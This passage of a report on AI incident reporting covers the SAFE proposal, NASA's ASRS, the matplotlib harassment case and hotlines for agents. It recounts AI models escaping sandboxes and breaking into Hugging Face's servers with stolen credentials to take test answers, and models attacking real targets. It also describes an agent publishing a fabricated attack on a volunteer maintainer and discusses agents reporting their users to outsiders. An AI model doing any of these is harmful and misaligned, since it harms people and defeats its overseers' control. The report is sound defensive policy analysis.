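These promises are useful, but they cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls. In the invented case, service A could still close the tester's account even if the lab adopted the safe harbour. A promise from NudeNet's publisher would not have bound Google. Companies also cannot authorise anyone to possess abuse images, so protection for people who find them by accident has to come from lawmakers and prosecutors.

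A company's disclosure rules can also conflict with FLARE-AI's main purpose. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic asks researchers in its policy not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing. But a researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models and sent one report to all of them might break Anthropic's rules by warning its competitors. Companies that agree to receive reports from FLARE-AI should state that reporters keep their safe harbour if they send the same report to other affected developers or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

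## Sharing AI incidents in confidence: the SAFE proposal and its aviation model

FLARE-AI mainly serves people who find flaws in someone else's AI system. A company whose own AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers has a harder choice, because anything it reports may help someone sue or fine it. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation published a proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential place to report such incidents. Its drafters modeled it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected American pilots' accounts of their own mistakes for 50 years.

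### How ASRS separates a report from its author

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United's pilots heard about it, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

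The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for such a system and asked NASA to design and run it. NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their certificates. ASRS opened in April 1976, and anyone involved in aviation can use it, including cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators.

The top of the form is an identity strip with the reporter's name, address and phone number. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the strip, stamps it with the date and posts it back. It deletes its electronic copy of the reporter's details and, after the analysis, destroys the original report. The public database contains only a version without names and with less precise dates, times and places.

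A report to ASRS is therefore confidential at first and later close to anonymous. NASA knows who wrote it only long enough to ask questions. After that, NASA has no name to leak or hand over to a court, and only the reporter has proof of having sent it.

### What a pilot gets for reporting within ten days

A pilot who has broken a rule may need that proof. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a certificate if four conditions hold:

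- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have.

The FAA may still formally find that the pilot broke the rule, since the waiver covers only the penalty.

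In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction, so Accascina heard permission to enter busy airspace when the controller had said to stay out. The plane crossed a corner of that airspace and nothing else happened. But the same words could mislead another pilot with worse consequences, and without a promise of protection Accascina would have had little reason to tell anyone.

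NASA's *UAS Safety Reporting* tells drone operators not to report accidents or crimes to ASRS, and the FAA's waiver does not cover them. This narrow immunity encourages people to be open about near misses and honest mistakes, but leaves the authorities free to punish the worst conduct.

### What 2.3 million reports show

By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports. NASA wrote that it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, but the same newsletter lists 8,846 for February, equivalent to about 9,500 in a 30-day month.

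Many people trust the system enough to use it, whatever the exact number of reports, but the count is a poor measure of safety. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, almost certainly because airlines flew much less during the pandemic. A rise could likewise come from more flights, more danger or more willingness to report. We also can't tell the effect of confidentiality from that of the penalty waiver using these figures, because pilots get both.

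Other organisations' responses to the reports provide better evidence. In February 2026, ASRS sent out 36 safety alerts, or about one for every 250 reports it received. ASRS cannot order repairs, but the recipients often respond. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge, so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and said it would correct them. Nobody knows whether either change prevented a crash, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

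The AI company TinyFish writes in *What the evidence list actually defines* that nobody has ever compromised an ASRS reporter's identity. This is plausible, since NASA destroys the originals, but TinyFish gives no source. It may be repeating an old claim, because it puts the number of reports at "over a million", less than half the current total. A record of breaches would also leave out any cases in which a colleague recognised the reporter from a published account.

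### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI had its own series of alarming incidents in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment, during an internal test of their hacking ability. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from Hugging Face's servers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased model, according to Mboizi's *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (2026). Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack, with help from an open model, before OpenAI contacted them.

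Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One of the attacks reached the systems of a real cybersecurity company.

Between the two disclosures, on 27 July, Nvidia and about two dozen other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops open tools for defending AI systems. It had more than 120 members when the Linux Foundation published the SAFE draft eight days later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, and one of the five had just been the victim of the kind of incident SAFE would cover.

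### Why the drafters want companies to share

*Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, 2026) argues that SAFE is needed mainly because organisations often investigate AI incidents internally and keep what they learn to themselves, as United did in 1974. The same problem led to ASRS. Red Hat describes the lessons as trapped inside individual companies. SAFE would collect reports in confidence, warn the organisations affected, identify safeguards that keep failing, and recommend better ones. The foundation wants it to focus on learning rather than blame.

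Ordinary flaw reporting doesn't suit AI agent incidents well. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that when an agent finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no CVE number to assign. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because companies rarely publish cases in which an agent tested a boundary and failed to get through.

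Nvidia's Justin Boitano argues in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* that experts would make better recommendations after an incident if they could read a recording of what the agent did. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can record everything the agent does, and Boitano compares it to an aircraft's flight recorder.

The comparison with aviation is useful, but it mixes up two parts of aviation safety. Flight recorders are mainly for investigating accidents, while ASRS collects people's own accounts and does not accept accident reports. SAFE would try both to investigate accidents and to collect people's accounts.

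### What members would have to report and keep

Members of SAFE would agree to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no permission to do so

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and members must report an event even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. The July incidents show why this rule is necessary, because a company can easily regard a test that reached the real internet as a setup mistake and leave it out of its incident records.

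After an incident, the member would preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls, activity traces, permissions and credentials, and any approvals people gave it. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), the evidence could also include configurations, model and safeguard versions, and a full timeline. Reviewers would ask whether a partner, such as a cloud provider, had undermined a safeguard the member was relying on.

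This is far more than a pilot sends to NASA, and it should make the findings easier to check. It also creates two risks. The approval records show which employee let the agent proceed, so removing the company's name would still leave individuals exposed. A file that contains working credentials would also be valuable to a thief, and hackers have already stolen P3's archive of crime tips. Members should cancel the credentials and replace people's names with codes before anyone outside the company sees the file.

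TinyFish raises a different objection, that a list of required evidence also determines which incidents an institution learns about. A large company probably records its agents' tool calls already, but a volunteer who runs an agent at home may have no logs. An exchange that expected all the listed evidence could easily set that volunteer's report aside.

If SAFE works, its most useful products may be the fixes it recommends. To keep agents from accidentally reaching real systems, the draft suggests blocking all network connections except those on an approved list, having someone independent check that the test environment is isolated, and stopping the agent automatically when its permissions are unclear. Blocking connections by default might well have prevented the Anthropic incidents. SAFE could also publish tests that let members verify a safeguard themselves. The results would be better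 evidence of progress than the number of reports.

### The reporting clock, applied to July 2026

SAFE members would tell affected organisations about an incident as soon as possible and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, warn customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

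The table uses the Hugging Face break-in to show how this would work, counting from two dates. The first is 16 July, when Hugging Face discovered the attack according to Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, though Hugging Face may have noticed it earlier. The second is 21 July, when OpenAI told the public and so certainly knew.

| Step | Deadline counted from Thursday 16 July | Deadline counted from Tuesday 21 July |
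|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | At once | At once |
| Warn customers whose data may be exposed | 19 July | 24 July |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | 22 July | 27 July |
| Publish a preliminary report | 15 August | 20 August |
| Publish an update on repairs | 14 October | 19 October |

OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, well before either deadline for a preliminary report, so SAFE's timetable would not have led to earlier disclosure. The victim already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long.

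The duty to warn the affected organisation could have mattered more, but only if OpenAI had noticed the attack before Hugging Face did. A deadline that starts at discovery cannot help while the operator is unaware that its agent has escaped. Flores writes that Anthropic did not check its own logs until OpenAI's disclosure. If so, such a deadline would have given Anthropic no reason to look earlier. Requiring members to search their logs regularly for unauthorised access would uncover more such cases than shortening the deadline.

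OpenAI was also not a member, so it would have had no duty to report to SAFE. As the victim, Hugging Face could have reported the attack, with records from its own servers. But OpenAI had the agents' prompts and reasoning, and without them SAFE's analysts could have worked out how the agents got in but probably not why they had tried.

### How closely does SAFE follow ASRS?

| Question | ASRS | SAFE, as drafted |
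|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Any individual | Members, mostly organisations |
| Is there a duty to report? | No | Yes, for those who join |
| Who receives the report? | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | The exchange itself |
| What happens to names? | NASA returns the identity strip and destroys the original | De-identification is a principle, without a working procedure |
| What does it cover? | Hazards, mistakes and near misses, but not accidents or crimes | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information and some near misses |
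| What protects the reporter from penalties? | The FAA's waiver | Nothing |
| What does the public see? | A searchable database, a newsletter and research | Members' preliminary reports and shared recommendations |
| What is the record so far? | Over 2.3 million reports since 1976 | None |

Read together, the rows on coverage and penalties show that SAFE would ask for the most damaging incidents while offering less protection than pilots get for minor ones. An agent that breaks into another company's servers, for example, has already caused harm, and someone may have committed a crime. By ASRS's standards, much of what SAFE's members would have to report is too serious for a confidential, penalty-free system.

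Confidentiality would also end sooner under SAFE than in aviation, where a pilot's name never appears beside the published account. A SAFE member would send a confidential report in the first week and then normally publish its own account within 30 days, revealing whose agent was involved. This is good for the public, but it means that for serious incidents SAFE would mostly delay identification rather than prevent it. SAFE could more easily keep its promise of confidentiality for near misses if it let members report those without publishing anything under their own names.

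Even then, removing names would work less well than it does in aviation. ASRS can hide one pilot's report among the thousands it receives each month. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a description of an unreleased model escaping from a hacking test might fit only two or three. SAFE would probably have to wait until it had enough incidents to combine before publishing.

### Who would hold the names?

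Accascina mainly criticizes SAFE for having no equivalent of NASA. ASRS reports go to NASA, a public body that neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. In the SAFE draft, governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and TinyFish notes that reports would go to the alliance. A company might reasonably hesitate to describe its worst failure to a group that includes its competitors and customers.

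The SAFE proposal accounts for part of this problem by recommending independent governance, with no single vendor or industry segment controlling the findings. On 2 September, control of the whole alliance moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation. This is an improvement because the foundation does not sell AI models, but it helped prepare the draft, and several of the companies that would submit reports were its partners in launching the alliance.

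Neutral governance also leaves open who can read a report before the names are removed. A board could represent every part of the industry and still let analysts on loan from member companies read the unedited reports. An earlier proposal, made by the Federation of American Scientists in 2024, addressed this more directly by suggesting an AI incident hub whose contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. SAFE could adopt the same rule by hiring a small outside team to receive reports, ask questions, remove the names and return a receipt, as NASA does. The members' analysts would then see only the edited version.

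Such a team would cost money and need to know a lot about AI. ASRS analysts have more than 600 years of aviation experience between them. Analysts who knew less about AI might remove a detail that explained the failure, or leave in one that identified the company.

Accascina also wants public institutions outside the industry, such as the OECD, to help define what counts as an incident, but without a veto or access to confidential reports. Accascina argues that early choices are hard to undo. By this account, the organisations that manage internet addresses took about 20 years to gain international legitimacy because their founders assumed they could add it later. Inviting comments on definitions need not delay a pilot scheme much, although wider consultation is slow and SAFE's drafters produced a proposal within eight days of the alliance's launch.

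A related dispute is over who decides what to publish. The drafters would allow publication subject to safety considerations, but Accascina asks whose safety they mean, since a company could describe damage to its reputation as a safety risk. Accascina would keep reports confidential and make lessons public, with narrow exceptions that expire and that someone other than the company reviews. That seems right for open-source developers in particular, because many of them will never join the alliance but run agents with the same weaknesses.

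### Would companies report without immunity?

Axios found no formal safe harbour in the draft. According to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, the draft says "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish concludes that opposing lawyers in a lawsuit can demand the evidence a member preserves for SAFE.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a near miss would cost a company $10 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business if it became public, and there is a 2% chance of that happening if the company says nothing. The expected cost of staying silent is then $200,000. If reporting to SAFE raises the chance of exposure to 20%, because more people know and there is a written record that lawyers could request, the expected cost of reporting is $2 million, so a manager considering only these figures would not report.

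The pilot's position is different in two ways. NASA doesn't pass the pilot's name to the FAA, so reporting barely changes the chance of being caught. If the FAA finds out about the violation some other way, the waiver removes the penalty.

Flores, however, argues that air traffic controllers can see a plane go astray without any report, whereas the public knew nothing about the AI incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. Flores's example is ROME, an agent that escaped during training at Alibaba. The team first took the escape for an ordinary security incident, and later described it in a few lines of a long paper that the press overlooked for months. If a company can hide an incident completely, even full immunity gives it no financial reason to report it. Accascina agreed that this was a good point, but replied only that SAFE would offer a common system of record where none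 exists now.

The drafters expect companies to take part anyway, because security teams already share information about threats. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback". More than 120 organisations quickly joined the alliance, but it also shares software tools, and none of them had yet had to report an embarrassing incident to SAFE. Existing threat sharing is also weak evidence, because it is usually about attackers, and it is much harder for a company to admit that its own agent behaved like one.

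Immunity could let careless companies escape responsibility, and Flores doubts that lawmakers would agree to it after the July disclosures. As a compromise, a legislature could adopt limits like those on the FAA's waiver. It could protect prompt reports of unintentional near misses, exclude crimes and repeated violations, and leave victims free to sue over real harm. Such a rule would not protect the Hugging Face break-in, but it would cover a report of an agent that tried to get past an access control, failed and stopped. Krell thinks reports of this kind are the most valuable, and they are also the ones companies can most easily hide.

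SAFE can't grant this protection itself, because it has no power over regulators or courts. Its members could at least sign a contract not to use one another's confidential reports in lawsuits or sales pitches. Outsiders could still sue, but companies would have one less reason to fear their rivals.

### What SAFE offers an individual volunteer

SAFE would accept independent security researchers as members, so a person without an employer might be able to take part. But its duties and deadlines suit organisations with lawyers and a security team, and the Linux Foundation's summary of the draft includes no promise of protection from retaliation. SAFE differs most from ASRS in that it would rely on companies to report, even though its drafters complain that companies keep the lessons from incidents to themselves. Under ASRS, a United pilot can report a near miss to NASA without asking the airline.

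Suppose a volunteer on an open-source agent project sees in the logs that another maintainer's agent probed a hospital's server overnight. If the project hasn't joined SAFE, nobody has a duty to report it. If it has joined, the project's leaders, who may be friends of the maintainer, would decide whether this was a reportable incident. A leader who resented the volunteer for raising the matter could remove the volunteer's access to the code without breaking any SAFE rule the foundation has described.

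SAFE could fix much of this by accepting reports directly from individuals, including people outside its membership, and by requiring members to promise not to retaliate or try to identify the reporter. Having an independent team hold the names would be even more important here, because the volunteer needs protection from the member itself. Until SAFE makes these changes, the volunteer would do better to warn the hospital privately or try one of the hotlines that let bystanders report agents.

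SAFE was still open to changes in September 2026, when THE Journal described it as a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as a current request for comments, and anyone can read the draft and suggest changes on GitHub. OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined the alliance when the Linux Foundation took it over, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*.

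A volunteer project can copy part of ASRS without waiting for any of this. One handler can keep the reporter's name apart from the report, ask any questions, give the reporter a dated and signed receipt, and then delete the name and the original message. The reporter can later use the receipt to prove that they spoke up. After the deletion, the project can no longer ask more questions or notice that several complaints came from the same person. This method therefore suits a report of something the handlers can check themselves, such as a failed test or an unsafe setting, much better than a complaint that depends on the reporter's word.

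## Unsafe agents: the matplotlib case and hotlines for AI agents

SAFE's rules would apply to companies that know which agents are theirs. But in February 2026, nobody could identify the operator of MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh's character after he rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python graphing library with about 130 million downloads a month. Seven months after the attack, two new hotlines offered AI agents a way to report other agents.

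### How a rejected change led to a public attack

Shambaugh had found a small possible speed improvement in matplotlib and listed it as a "good first issue", a task meant for beginners. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts, that writing up the issue took longer than making the change himself would have, but he wanted to give a newcomer something to learn from.

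A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun then submitted the change as pull request 31132, according to Willison (2026). Matplotlib requires that any new code involve a human who understands it. According to its website, the account belonged to an AI agent, so Shambaugh closed the request on 10 February.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The post accused him of gatekeeping, speculated that he felt threatened, used personal information found online and presented invented details as facts. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

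Shambaugh asked for help identifying who or what was behind the account. Robert Lehmann, a reader, showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub. The record showed 59 hours of continuous work, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Nobody works that long without a break, so software must have been running the account, though a person could still have ordered that one post.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They called the agent a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and said they had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and the account soon stopped posting.

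### Nobody to report the agent to

Shambaugh could complain in several places, but none of them could do much. GitHub could block the account, but the agent ran on its operator's own system and could have continued elsewhere. Removing the account would also have destroyed evidence, so he asked GitHub's staff to keep the account.

A complaint to an AI company would not have worked well either. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects an AI model to a user's files, programs and online accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The blogger Theahura points out in *Tech Things* that if someone runs such an agent on their own computer, there is no company to report them to.

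Shambaugh described the legal route in an interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026). He would have had to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena Google to find out whose it was, and he might still not have learned a name. By the time of the interview, he also thought the post was not libellous, because its false statements had not seriously damaged his reputation.

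The AI Incident Database recorded the case as *Incident 1373* but could not resolve it. The entry lists both the operator and the model as unidentified. The codes of conduct that open-source projects use for people would not have helped much, because the committees that enforce them can only warn or ban an operator they can find.

People could reach the operator directly only through the agent. The agent told the operator about the criticism, and the operator answered, "you should act more professional". But when it told the operator about comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". Anyone who complained to the account was therefore complaining to the agent they were complaining about, and hoping it would pass the message on.

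Shambaugh gave the agent's operator a way to come forward anonymously. The operator could write to him, include a unique key in the message, and post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled the account could do both. A conduct committee could use the same method to check that an anonymous email comes from the pseudonymous contributor it claims to come from, but not to check whether its contents are true.

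He also found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. That was sensible, because an angry crowd could easily have picked the wrong person.

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce these rules. Public registration would conflict with the pseudonyms many open communities allow. A platform could instead keep a contact address for each agent's operator and forward complaints without revealing it. A malicious operator would give a false address, but a careless one might not, and Shambaugh thinks the operator in the matplotlib case was probably careless.

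### What going public achieved and cost

Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing his side of the story. His posts brought him Lehmann's help and probably encouraged the operator to come forward, since the operator's statement mentions "the mob". But the operator took six days to do so, and in the meantime the agent kept sending code to other projects.

Publicity also spread the attack. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion on GitHub. The technology site Ars Technica then attributed quotes to him that an AI tool had made up. It retracted the article and its reporter apologised. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, apparently to profit from the attention.

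In a reply to the operator quoted in *Tech Things*, Shambaugh wrote that the affair had "completely upended my life", though he didn't expect lasting damage. By 9 March he told Weiss that he was more excited than before about volunteering and that the attack hadn't bothered him personally. He worried instead that other people might believe it, and that someone could use the same tools against many targets at once.

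He was unusually well prepared. He recognised the author as software, so he didn't fear that it was a violent stranger, and he had already had his personal details removed from the databases of companies that sell them. A volunteer without these advantages would need someone else, such as the project's security or conduct team, to collect the evidence, contact GitHub and perhaps write the public reply.

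Confidentiality could not have protected Shambaugh once the agent had published his name. A project could protect its maintainers earlier by using a shared account to reject agents' code, so that the rejection could be traced only to the team. Human contributors should still know who is reviewing their work, so this would make sense only for accounts clearly run by agents.

### What a report about an agent should contain

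A report about an agent needs more information than a complaint about a person, which can start with a name and a description of what they did. The agent's account, its software and the person responsible for it are separate, and each can change without the others.

| What handlers need | Why they need it | What people learned about MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| The account, with links to what it posted | To find its other activity and warn other projects | A GitHub account and a blog |
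| The operator | To get an explanation and hold someone responsible | An anonymous person, after six days |
| The model and instructions at the time | To find the cause, since either may change later | Several unnamed models and a later copy of the instructions |
| Logs | To see what the agent did and whether a person ordered it | GitHub activity only |
| Someone able to stop it | Because banning an account leaves the agent running | The operator |

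Few reporters can supply all of this, and handlers should not reject a report because it names no operator or model. A link, a screenshot and the time are enough to start with.

The instructions can be especially hard to reconstruct. An OpenClaw agent has a text file called SOUL.md that describes its personality, and both the operator and the agent can edit it. The version the operator published described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. A handler who sees only the current file can't tell which instructions the agent was following when it wrote the attack, so operators should keep dated copies.

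Because logs were missing, it was also unclear whether the agent had acted on its own. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Reading the operator's messages to the agent would probably have settled this in minutes.

He argues that the answer matters little to everyone else, since either way the technology makes harassment easy and hard to trace. He is right about stopping the agent, but a committee deciding what to do about the operator would need to know. Ordering an attack on a maintainer is harassment, while failing to supervise an agent is negligence, which might call for conditions on running agents rather than a permanent ban.

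*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, sorts the possible causes of an incident into three types. System-related causes come from how developers built the AI, including its training data. Contextual causes come from the situation, such as hostile text that an agent reads and follows. Cognitive causes are errors in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request. All three could have contributed to the matplotlib case. The models' training would be a system-related cause, the SOUL.md file might count as contextual, and treating a routine rejection as prejudice looks like a cognitive error.

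To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools. Some of the most useful records, such as the agent's browsing history and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), are also the most private. Incident reports mostly rely on public information and leave these records out. GovAI's framework therefore has separate recommendations for what a report should include and for what developers and deployers should keep and give investigators on request.

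This division suits volunteer projects. A reporter can send what is publicly visible, and handlers can ask the operator to preserve the rest. Handlers should ask only for the relevant hours of the log. Writing the attack took the agent one or two hours of its 59-hour session, so that request would cover less than 4% of the log. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts on a separate virtual machine, but many people give OpenClaw access to their email and private messages. A full log from one of those agents could expose friends and colleagues who had nothing to do with the incident.

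If the operator can be reached, the handler should ask them to pause the agent and copy its records before deleting anything. Shutting the agent down completely may erase evidence, but leaving a harmful agent running in order to gather more evidence would be worse.

### ClawHub: hiding an add-on automatically

A dangerous component is easier to stop than a whole agent. OpenClaw users can add functions by downloading "skills", packages of automated instructions, from the public site ClawHub. Baker Botts' *What Is OpenClaw and Why Should You Care* explains that ClawHub hosts thousands of skills from the community, and that OpenClaw can run commands and read and change files. A malicious skill could therefore do a lot of damage. Agents may also install skills without being asked, as MJ Rathbun's operator allowed it to do.

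ClawHub lets users report a skill and automatically hides it after enough reports. This is much faster than waiting for a volunteer moderator to act, but people can abuse it by coordinating to report a harmless skill.

The right threshold depends on how many victims notice a problem. Suppose 1% of the people who install a malicious skill report it. The expected number of installations before ClawHub hides it is then

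threshold ÷ share of users who report it

With an invented threshold of five reports, this is 5 ÷ 0.01, or 500 installations. A threshold of 25 would raise it to 2,500. A skill with 500 installations a day would reach the first total in one day and the second in five.

A higher threshold would also make it slightly harder to remove a rival's skill with false reports, but it would leave thousands more people exposed. An attacker would need 25 accounts instead of five, and one person with a few AI agents might manage that in an afternoon.

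A low threshold with quick human review seems better. Hiding an honest developer's skill for a day is annoying but reversible, while a stolen password may cause harm for years. The site should tell the developer why the skill is hidden without saying who reported it, and restore it promptly if the reports are false. It could also count only reports from accounts with some history, and suspend people who repeatedly send false ones.

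Counting reports works badly against attacks on a small group. If only 100 people install a skill and 1% report it, the site would get about one report, so a threshold of five would almost never be reached and the skill would stay visible. A user with good evidence, such as the line of code that sends passwords elsewhere, needs a private way to reach a moderator who can act on a single report. Hiding a skill also doesn't remove it from computers that already have it, so the site should warn those users directly if it can.

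### Two hotlines that agents can contact

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on 16 September 2026 that two new hotlines let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. They are the AI Contact Hotline, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and agenthotline.ai. Both appeared that month, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Also in September, volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

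Agents were already writing to people they had found on their own. The security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted two such emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* and called them "vaguely coherent". One came from an agent with $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Schneier suspects agents write to him because their training data suggests he is someone to contact about security problems. A hotline at least sends such messages to people who have agreed to read them.

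The main security warning is that anyone who has a conversation's web address can read the conversation and post to it, so the address works like a password. The benefit of this design is that an agent can return to the address for a reply without needing an email account.

An agent may find it hard to keep the address secret. OpenClaw agents don't remember earlier sessions and rely on saved files instead, so an agent would have to save the address to read a reply the next day. Its operator can normally read its files and logs. If the report is about the operator, the operator can then see the accusation and even post a message withdrawing it in the agent's name.

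Someone who obtained the address could also pose as the hotline's staff and ask the agent for more files or give it harmful instructions. Handlers should therefore keep sensitive details out of their replies and check important messages some other way. The agent's software should treat anything in the conversation as untrusted text, even if it appears to come from the hotline.

Before letting an agent use a hotline, an operator should find out who reads the messages, whether any become public, and how long the hotline keeps them. A person should ask the same questions before emailing a conduct committee, but an agent can send thousands of private files before anyone thinks to check.

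### Why let an agent report at all?

Agents may see misconduct that people miss. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues this about AI companies, where agents increasingly do the research and employees may no longer follow the details. In its main example, an agent working on training code finds that an outside account can access unreleased models. It then learns that its own user granted the access and switched off the security alerts. Telling the user would only warn the person responsible, so the agent reports privately through the company's internal channel.

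People also risk their jobs and reputations by reporting, whereas an agent has no career to risk. Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d’autres IA* (2026) mentions tests in which some AI systems already detected and reported cheating or suspicious behaviour. But spotting a staged problem in a test is easier than judging a real one when much of the context is missing.

It is also unclear how much such reports would add inside a company that already monitors its agents closely, as *AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges. They would probably add more in open communities. Nobody was monitoring MJ Rathbun, and another agent working on the same project might have noticed the attack on Shambaugh and alerted the maintainers. But the attack was public, and Shambaugh saw it immediately. Agent reports would be most useful for problems people can't see, such as a shared tool quietly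 copying private data.

### False alarms and planted reports

Even accurate agents could overwhelm a hotline. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, and 100 of these involve real misconduct. If the agents report 90% of the real cases and wrongly report 1% of the rest, the hotline receives 90 true reports and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one report in 100 is real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false reports, and nearly half of all reports would be real. The figures are invented, but they show why a hotline needs agents that are good at noticing misconduct and very rarely raise false alarms.

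Agents can avoid many false alarms by checking before they report. *AIs as Whistleblowers* describes an agent that discovers someone has removed three safety tests as unreliable. It looks up the history and learns that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones. In the invented project where a maintainer deleted a failed safety test, an agent that made the same check would find no approval and no replacement, which would justify a report.

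A dishonest person could also plant a report. To damage a colleague, they might leave fabricated evidence where an agent will find it, or they might write to the hotline while pretending to be an agent. One early study that Shambaugh mentions estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents. Handlers should treat an agent's report as a tip and look for evidence they can check themselves, such as a public post or a line of code. Reports from several agents are not independent if the agents all read the same forged file.

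### Private data and the operator's own channels

An agent that reports to an outsider may reveal private information about its user. It might attach a whole document to support one sentence, or include a customer's medical details without recognising that they are irrelevant. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes a passage from the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic calls whistleblowing by the model unintended behaviour. Anthropic also reports a small number of cases in which the model risked accidentally disclosing confidential information.

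A hotline could reduce this risk by asking for a short description first and accepting no attachments. Its staff could then request specific evidence from someone with the authority to release it. This would slow some investigations, but a hotline full of stolen or private files would endanger everyone, including its staff.

A report from an agent may also expose the agent's user to retaliation. Suppose an employee's agent notices that a manager has falsified a safety test and sends a tip without telling the employee. If the company traces the tip, it will find the employee's account and may punish them for a report they didn't know about. A hotline should therefore protect the user's identity as carefully as it would protect a human reporter's.

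The hardest question is whether an agent should ever report outside its operator's channels. Inside a company, it can report to a security or compliance team instead of its user. That team has more context, and private data stays within the company. But an internal channel can fail if senior managers are involved in the misconduct or someone has sabotaged it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* leaves open what an agent should do then, and whether it should contact someone such as the police if it has no approved external route.

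For now, operators should decide in advance whether an agent may report externally. An agent that contacts outsiders whenever it distrusts its operator could do serious harm through a single misunderstanding, and many people would refuse to use it. But if agents need permission to report externally, a dishonest operator won't give it. People, other companies' monitoring and agents with different operators would have to catch those cases.

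As a middle course, an open-source project could publish a private security address and state that any agent working on its code may use it to report problems in that project. Operators would know the rule before sending agents there, and reports about the project's code or another contributor's agent would go to the project's maintainers instead of a stranger. The project should provide a second address for reports about the maintainers and allow agents to send only information it can already access.

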